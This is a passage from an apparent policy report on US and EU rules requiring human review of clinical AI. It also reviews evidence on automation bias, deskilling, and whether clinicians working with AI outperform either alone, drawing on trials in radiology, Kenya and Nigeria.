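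Alabama comes closest to the European approach. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* reserves denials for a professional "competent to evaluate any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" in light of the patient's circumstances. Such a reviewer arguably has to know how the AI can go wrong as well as know medicine. From January 2027, Georgia's law bars the AI from superseding the judgment of the clinician who takes part in the review.

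These insurance rules are easier to write than rules for hospitals, for two reasons. First, a denial is a distinct event with a date, a letter and a right of appeal, while a hospital ward uses AI in hundreds of small choices about whom to see and what to check. Second, legislators know which error they most want to prevent. They let software approve care but not refuse it, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can harm the patient. Hospitals have no equally safe option, since a sepsis model that fails to raise an alarm can be as dangerous as one that prompts an unnecessary antibiotic. A missed alarm also leaves the clinician with nothing to review.

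### State laws on treatment

State legislatures have considered many bills on AI in health care, but most fail. The *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), from the consultancy Manatt Health, counts more than 280 bills in 2026 and 33 new laws in 22 states, a total that Tanner dates to the end of July. Around the start of October, California's governor signed three more laws that significantly affect health care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

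Totals vary by tracker and by what each one includes. Manatt's figures include laws on consumer chatbots, which account for 12 of the 33. Manatt also reports that six states passed laws on insurers' use of AI, but at least seven did: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington. *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (Lattof, 2026), a memo for Colorado's legislature, used a different database and found that the number of bills grew from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025. The growth is clear on any count, but one tracker's 168 and another's 280 are not reliably comparable.

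Of the 46 bills in Manatt's 2026 count, only seven became laws on AI in clinical care, and most of those deal with mental health. They draw on a law Illinois passed in 2025. A licensed therapist in Illinois may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Colorado and Maine passed similar laws in 2026, which also make the therapist responsible for everything the AI produces. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve any services that involve AI.

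Texas has a wider rule, also from 2025, that covers hospital doctors as well as therapists. Practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they are using it. The review requirement is light, because a doctor can review a record without reconsidering the diagnosis in it.

A newer Texas rule for behaviour analysts, who treat conditions such as autism, is much more exact. The analyst must personally check that AI-assisted treatment materials are accurate and based on evidence, and document the check in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, the analyst must consider whether a less intrusive one would work, weigh the benefits against the harm, and write down the reasons. Few other rules in this field specify what the human reviewer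 should consider.

None of the mental health laws would affect a deterioration score on a surgical ward. Colorado's general AI law might have applied more broadly in hospitals, but in May 2026 legislators replaced it with a narrower version that gives health care providers minimal duties and exempts FDA-regulated devices. Unlike most of the year's bills, California's AB 1979 directly addressed hospitals' use of AI.

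Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have taken the opposite approach and licensed AI services themselves, with tiers based on their autonomy and a state board to supervise them. Both legislatures adjourned for the year, and Manatt expected neither bill to advance. Such a law would abandon the principle behind all the others, that a human holds the licence.

### What an inspector could check

A requirement for human review is only useful if someone can tell whether the review took place. The rules differ a good deal in the evidence of review they produce.

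| Rule | What the human must do or be able to do | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Understand the basis of a recommendation | Product labelling, usability tests |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, override and stop the system | Design documents, training records, logs |
| California SB 1120 | Decide whether to deny care | Reviewer's licence, case file |
| Washington SB 5395 | Decide after considering three kinds of information | Credentials on the denial letter, case file, audit of policies |
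| Utah SB 319 | Use independent medical judgment | Case file, reviewer's reasons if written |
| Illinois therapy law | Review and approve AI treatment plans | Therapist's approval |
| Texas behaviour analyst rule | Verify the output and weigh alternatives | Written reasons in the client's file |

A reviewer's involvement is the easiest part of human review to prove. Washington insurers must put the responsible clinician's credentials and specialties on every denial letter, and Iowa's review organisations must attest to the reviewer's qualifications. A regulator can confirm from these documents that a suitable person was involved, but not how much attention that person paid.

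A clinician's understanding is harder to check, because most of the evidence comes from before the software is used on a patient. The FDA can read a product's label and judge whether a typical doctor would understand it. A European inspector will be able to look at a hospital's training records. Both checks are worthwhile because they help show whether the clinician had a fair chance to understand the output, but a doctor who passed a training course can still misread a risk score months later.

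An inspector would have to compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions to find out whether the human really decided. Washington's insurers must report each year what percentage of their denials AI assisted. It would be more informative to report how often reviewers rejected a recommendation to deny, though constant agreement may reflect either inattention or an accurate system. Computer records of how long the reviewer had the patient's file open would help to separate the two, because nobody can consider a long medical history in four seconds.

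Time limits are simpler to enforce, but they can work against careful review. Since January 2026 CMS has run a programme called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to review certain requests in traditional Medicare in six states. CMS found one company, Vertix Health, out of compliance with a 72-hour deadline. Washington's new law gives insurers three days to answer a standard electronic request and one day to answer an urgent one. These limits protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few reviewers is more likely to be caught missing a deadline than doing superficial reviews.

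The freedom to refuse leaves the least evidence. An inspector can test whether the software has an override button, and a log can record each use, but logs don't show the overrides a nurse decided against because she expected trouble from her manager. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers have authority, which an inspector could look for in a hospital's policies. The California Nurses Association favours barring employers from punishing staff who override AI. Under such a rule, the evidence would come from disciplinary files and staff complaints, which a regulator of medical software would not normally read.

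## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Human review protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Researchers test this by showing clinicians incorrect output, usually planted, and counting how often they accept it. Clinicians catch some of these errors but miss many. The number they miss depends on the task, their experience and what they see on the screen.

### Two experiments from 2023

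Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. About half of the participants also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

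Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 76% of the time with the sound model, or 77% if they also saw its explanations. With the biased model, their accuracy fell to 62%. Explanations raised it only to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the explanations should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

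The result raises doubts about the FDA's exemption, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. It shows that clinicians can look at the basis for a prediction and still fail to act on what they see. The experiment doesn't refute the exemption, because a highlighted X-ray explains little and the FDA asks developers to disclose much more. California's Assembly Committee on Health went further in its analysis of AB 2575, citing the study as evidence that a "clinician-in-the-loop" does not overcome the problems of a poorly performing system.

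In the same year, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

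| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, so the gap between the columns overstates how much worse radiologists do with wrong advice than with none.

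Experience gave better protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated these scans as clear in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune, but both experiments found novices the easiest to mislead. Hospitals often rely on junior doctors at night, when there are fewer senior colleagues to ask.

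Physicians may make these errors just as readily when the advice comes from a person. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Automation bias might therefore be partly an ordinary habit of deferring to advice when unsure, as doctors also do with consultants and textbooks.

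### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model explains its answers in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive than a wrong score with no explanation. Researchers began to test this in randomised trials in 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the vignettes. Around 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

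Physicians who received only sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the advice in the second group was still sound, so a single wrong suggestion probably hurt performance more than these averages show.

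All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The European approach to oversight relies on trained overseers who are aware of automation bias. The course was not enough in this trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians could consult the AI's advice, which was wrong in three of six cases. Those who also saw warnings about its reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Doctors can evidently catch some errors that they miss without such warnings.

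Planted errors may be more or less convincing than a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by using a model's real mistakes. Their 46 participants, who worked in dermatology across 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw the model's answer with extracts from the guidelines and textbook it cited, judged whether each extract supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

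The assistance raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answer, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Most of the right answers were abandoned when the model was wrong but at least one of its citations seemed to support it. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases in which the model was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support it.

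Physicians did not reliably notice when an extract concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that mattered. No source could really have supported a wrong answer. Developers add citations so that doctors can check answers, but in these cases a plausible citation may have replaced checking.

The finding is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in an extract and to change their mind. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the X-ray experiment, where showing clinicians more of the model's reasoning also failed to protect them.

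### Starting from a draft

Anchoring, a separate problem from automation bias, means relying too heavily on the first information one receives, whether or not one trusts the source. The participants in the dermatology study committed to an answer before they saw the model's. But a doctor who opens a draft discharge summary or a pre-filled sepsis order starts from the software's version, and may never form her own to compare it with.

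PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

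A draft can also change what a doctor advises without containing an obvious error. The Assembly Committee on Health describes a study of messages from cancer patients in which physicians seemed to adopt the language model's clinical assessment, although they were supposed to use the model only to express their own. The committee was concerned that a doctor might not realise this was happening. A record of overrides would not reveal it, because the doctor would not know there was anything to override.

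Reviewing drafts is still far better than filing them unread. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, which would be an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. Omissions were especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recall something not on the page. They were also the most common fault in Stanford's discharge summaries.

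### When errors are rare or time is short

Complacency means that a reviewer stops checking carefully. A reviewer who has seen the software get hundreds of cases right has little reason to examine the next one closely, and when the software flags nothing, she may assume that nothing is wrong.

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of mammogram readers in a 2026 pilot study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With the tool, readers also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods. This is consistent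 with readers missing cancers because they looked less, but it can't show that this was the cause.

The same readers handled the opposite error better with AI than without it. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly dismissed 39% with AI and 21% without. A mark directs the reader to one spot, which she can inspect and reject. If the tool marks nothing, she has to search the whole image as thoroughly as if she had no help. Requiring a clinician to approve each output therefore does little to catch what the tool misses, as when a sepsis tool fails to raise an alarm.

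AI errors were far more common in that study than they would be in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a more realistic error rate, in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

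That is one harmful reading in about 440, and one for every ten errors the software made. The second figure is much better than the mammography results, which suggests that specialists can be good reviewers when the software is accurate and they can see the evidence for themselves. But the trial had no comparison group with frequent errors, so it can't show whether the pathologists were less watchful because errors were rare.

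*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the best available test of time pressure, only partly supports the FDA's view that haste makes automation bias worse. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first unaided and then with AI, sometimes under time pressure. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after the expert saw incorrect AI advice. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong estimate after seeing correct advice.

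Time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to bad advice, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. There were too few cases to test this pattern statistically. Estimating cells on a slide is also a poor stand-in for deciding in minutes whether a patient has sepsis, because the slide contains everything the expert needs. A ward doctor under time pressure may have to skip the examination that would have exposed the AI's error.

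### Too many false alarms

Software that is often obviously wrong can cause alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss true warnings along with false ones. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which reviewers accept too much of what the software produces.

The Epic Sepsis Model came from the company behind one of the main American electronic health record systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

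These figures imply that about 66 of 1,000 hospital patients would develop sepsis. The model would raise alerts for 22 of them and miss the other 44, and it would also raise alerts for roughly 160 patients without sepsis. A nurse who received an alert would have a 12% chance of finding sepsis, compared with nearly 7% for a patient chosen at random, so the alert would give her very little information. She could reasonably give every alert low priority and would usually be right, but she would risk overlooking the 22 correct alerts too.

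The study measured the model's accuracy, not how many alerts staff ignored. The evidence for alert fatigue comes mainly from simpler tools, such as medication alerts, most of which staff override. It is reasonable to infer that staff would treat sepsis alerts the same way if seven out of eight were false, but the study doesn't confirm this.

The case also shows that even attentive clinicians can fail to notice that a model performs badly. Doctors and nurses used this one routinely without recognising how poor it was. Sánchez notes that they saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge accuracy across a whole population. A nurse can tell that a particular alert was false, but she has no alert to assess for the 44 patients the model missed. The hospital or the developer has to find those patients by comparing the model's output with the hospital's records of who had sepsis.

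### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers also need to be able to do the task themselves, or they have nothing to compare the software's answer with. Critics worry that routine use of AI will erode this ability, a process called deskilling. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

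Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well experienced doctors performed without AI once they were used to working with it. At four Polish centres that introduced AI tools for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, they compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in the three months before the tools arrived and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, that rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the fall could plausibly have been as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

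The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was greater in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. But centres with unusually high rates in one short period often fall back towards the average in the next, so this pattern is not strong evidence that good doctors lose more skill.

The study's main weakness is that it compared results before and after AI was introduced, rather than randomly assigning some doctors to use AI and others to go without it. Anything else that changed over those six months, such as the season or the mix of patients, could have contributed. After the tools arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for particular patients, but it doesn't make the patients in the second period comparable to those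 in the first. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last.

A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

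The Norwegian trial is larger and the researchers planned it in advance, but it does not settle the question. Its results for experienced doctors do not rule out a moderate decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Unlike the Polish study, which counted adenomas of any size, it counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill in finding smaller ones.

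People who learn with AI from the start may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish doctors after their training and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to generalise from, but the result suggests we shouldn't assume that AI can only weaken trainees' skills. Taken together, the colonoscopy studies are a stronger reason to check whether doctors can still work unaided than to claim that AI makes them worse.

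### From the experiment to the ward

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise notes that randomised research on language models has mostly tested fixed texts or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A participant who doubts the AI's diagnosis cannot go back to the patient, repeat a blood test or phone a colleague, and a wrong answer harms no one. On a ward, a pharmacist or a senior doctor may also catch an error that the first reviewer missed. But ward doctors are interrupted and have other patients waiting, which most experiments leave out. It is therefore hard to say whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors at work.

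The errors are also unrealistically frequent. The AI was wrong in half of the cases for the ChatGPT users who received flawed advice, in 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms and in 22% of the drafted replies to patients, compared with 2.3% of the lung samples. Researchers need frequent errors because a trial with a realistic error rate would have to be enormous to measure how people respond. But participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily clinicians accept a rare one.

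The acceptance rates therefore show that qualified people, including trained and experienced ones, often accept wrong output, but not how often a hospital's reviewers let an error through. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom harm, so the lack of large studies showing harm from AI is not good evidence that it is safe.

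## Do clinicians working with AI outperform either alone?

A clinician who misses many of the AI's errors can still improve the final result by catching others, but she can also reject correct output. Whether her review reduces errors overall depends on how often she does each and how often the AI is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors the clinician corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs she overrides. The errors left after her review are the AI errors she didn't correct and the new ones she introduced.

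total error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and a clinician corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. The AI makes 50 errors and the clinician corrects 30, which leaves 20. She also introduces 28.5 errors by overriding correct outputs, so the total is 48.5, or 1.5 fewer than the AI makes alone. If the hospital then buys a model that is wrong only 1% of the time and she reviews it in the same way, her review raises the number of errors from 10 to 33.7.

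| AI error rate | Errors without review | AI errors she misses | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

Review helps only if the errors she corrects outnumber the ones she introduces, that is, if ec > (1 − e)o. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

e > o / (c + o)

If a clinician corrects 60% of the AI's errors (c) and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs (o), the break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, it does better without her. A clinician who never overrode a correct output would reduce errors whatever the AI's error rate. One who rejected right and wrong outputs equally often would help only if the AI was wrong more than half the time.

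The formula rests on strong assumptions. It treats every output as either right or wrong, and it assumes that a clinician who corrects an error replaces it with the right answer rather than another wrong one. It also holds c and o constant as the AI improves. In practice, a reviewer who rarely sees an error may check less carefully, which would lower c, but she may also override the AI less often, which would lower o.

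The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught AI error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the break-even error rate falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%, and reviewing the better model becomes worthwhile again. In Utah's prescription pilot, second physicians approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first physicians had questioned, so review may have delayed twice as many good renewals as doubtful ones. Review could still be worthwhile there, since a short delay usually harms a patient less than a dangerous refill.

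Researchers usually test whether clinicians make fewer errors with AI than without it. To outperform either alone, the clinician and the AI together must also make fewer errors than the AI does by itself, and a legal requirement for human review depends on that comparison.

### Experiments on combining people and AI

The best summary of the research as of 2024, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved on people's performance when people were the stronger party, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was stronger, as the formula would predict for a low e.

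Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found this pattern among doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with the usual sources only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

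The trial didn't test why, but Sánchez notes that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The result doesn't hold for every task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a similar trial that tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

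GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the pattern may no longer hold. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the 2024 work using AI agents to find and read new experiments and extract their results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

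The second figure calls for some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, which is necessary to show whether the human added anything. The result therefore rests on 54 experiments, which varied widely. The analysis also covers all kinds of work, including creative tasks, and many of its participants were not professionals. "The better of the two" is a demanding benchmark, because researchers can pick the winner after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand.

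The most useful finding for hospitals is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task than when they did not divide it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But the finding raises the possibility that the problem is having a person redo or approve the AI's work, rather than involving a person at all.

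### Microsoft's simulated patients

The largest recent claim for AI working alone comes from Microsoft. Its system, MAI-DxO, directs several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, along with Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

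The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's 2025 version of the test. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 doctors in that version had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and solved 19.9% of the hard cases. The emergency cases matter more than the hard ones because journals publish unusual cases, and most patients don't have unusual conditions. A lead of 33 percentage points on ordinary emergencies is hard to dismiss as skill at solving puzzles.

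However, the physicians were all generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases as complex as the journal's in real hospitals. Both sets of cases were also simulations. The test could show whether the system reached the expected diagnosis, but, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, it did not establish how patients would have fared. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

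These figures compare AI with physicians, not with physicians reviewing the AI, but the formula can be used to estimate how accurate review would have to be. Suppose a generalist could correct the system's errors on the hard cases as often as generalists solved those cases themselves, 36% of the time. This is probably generous, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be among the hardest. At the AI's error rate of 17%, she would do worse than the AI alone if she overrode more than about 7% of its correct answers. For the emergency cases, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 12%.

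A doctor would find it hard to stay within those limits. Without AI, generalists got 64% of the hard cases wrong, so she would often disagree with the system when it was right, and she would have to give up her own answer nearly every time. In the experiments on automation bias, deferring to the AI was a failing because the researchers had planted errors. With a system this accurate, a reviewer has to defer most of the time or she will do more harm than good. It is hard to defer that often and still look for the one case in six where the system is wrong.

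### Breast screening in Sweden

Fewer trials have involved real patients, and they test something different. The strongest is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

Under standard practice there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still read every mammogram, but the software's score determined how many read each one.

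The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates among 105,934 women as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The trial concluded that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance. The difference in rates is small enough to be chance, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better at preventing interval cancers.

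Radiologists' reading workload nevertheless fell by 44%, while screening detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the false-positive rate was no higher. Extra detections are not always a benefit, because some screen-detected cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which screening failed to find, are therefore a better test.

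MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most women. But it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved the result. It also shows that the amount of human review can safely vary from case to case. A law requiring two people to read every image would have prohibited the better arrangement.

### AI as the reviewer in Kenya

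Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had AI review clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide most primary care in Kenya, see the patient and make the decisions. AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks their notes in the background. A green tick means no concerns and a yellow bell means moderate ones. A red pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing, warns of possible danger to the patient.

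*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

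In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not, even though Penda judged the alerts generally sound. Penda responded by coaching officers and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues, after which they acted on more of the alerts.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the group without AI. These raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and officer,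 the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial therefore rules out a large benefit to patients over two weeks but not a modest one. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a difference harder to detect. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool could also have mattered a great deal in a few cases without noticeably changing the average. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits AI Consult with a diagnosis she would have missed in a child who "would have just gone home".

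As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. But the officers still rejected much good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. Penda left every decision to the officer, and as a result, patients in these cases missed out on good advice more often than they avoided bad advice.

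### A second opinion in Nigeria

Both Penda studies judged the quality of care partly from written notes, which leave out whatever the clinician failed to see or record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

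The health workers said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 selected patients saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had examined the same patients did not.

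Much of that disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more treatment. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the treating physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that the extra treatment would work for them. The study can't show which group was right, but it is a reason to be wary of any result based only on reading notes, including the better notes at Penda.

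Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the health workers filtered the advice, using the physician's own plan as the standard. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and the other 47% would not. The health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 30% of the rest. In the formula, c (the share of unhelpful recommendations they rejected) was therefore about 70%, and o (the share of helpful ones they rejected) was about 63%. Out of every 100 recommendations, they made the wrong choice on 47, the same number as if they had accepted everything.

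That calculation counts all recommendations as equally important and relies on another language model to classify them. The health workers also had less training than a hospital doctor and knew they weren't responsible for the patient's treatment. Even so, this is one of the few direct measurements of people filtering recommendations for real patients, and it showed no benefit from the filtering.

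### Does better AI make review unnecessary?

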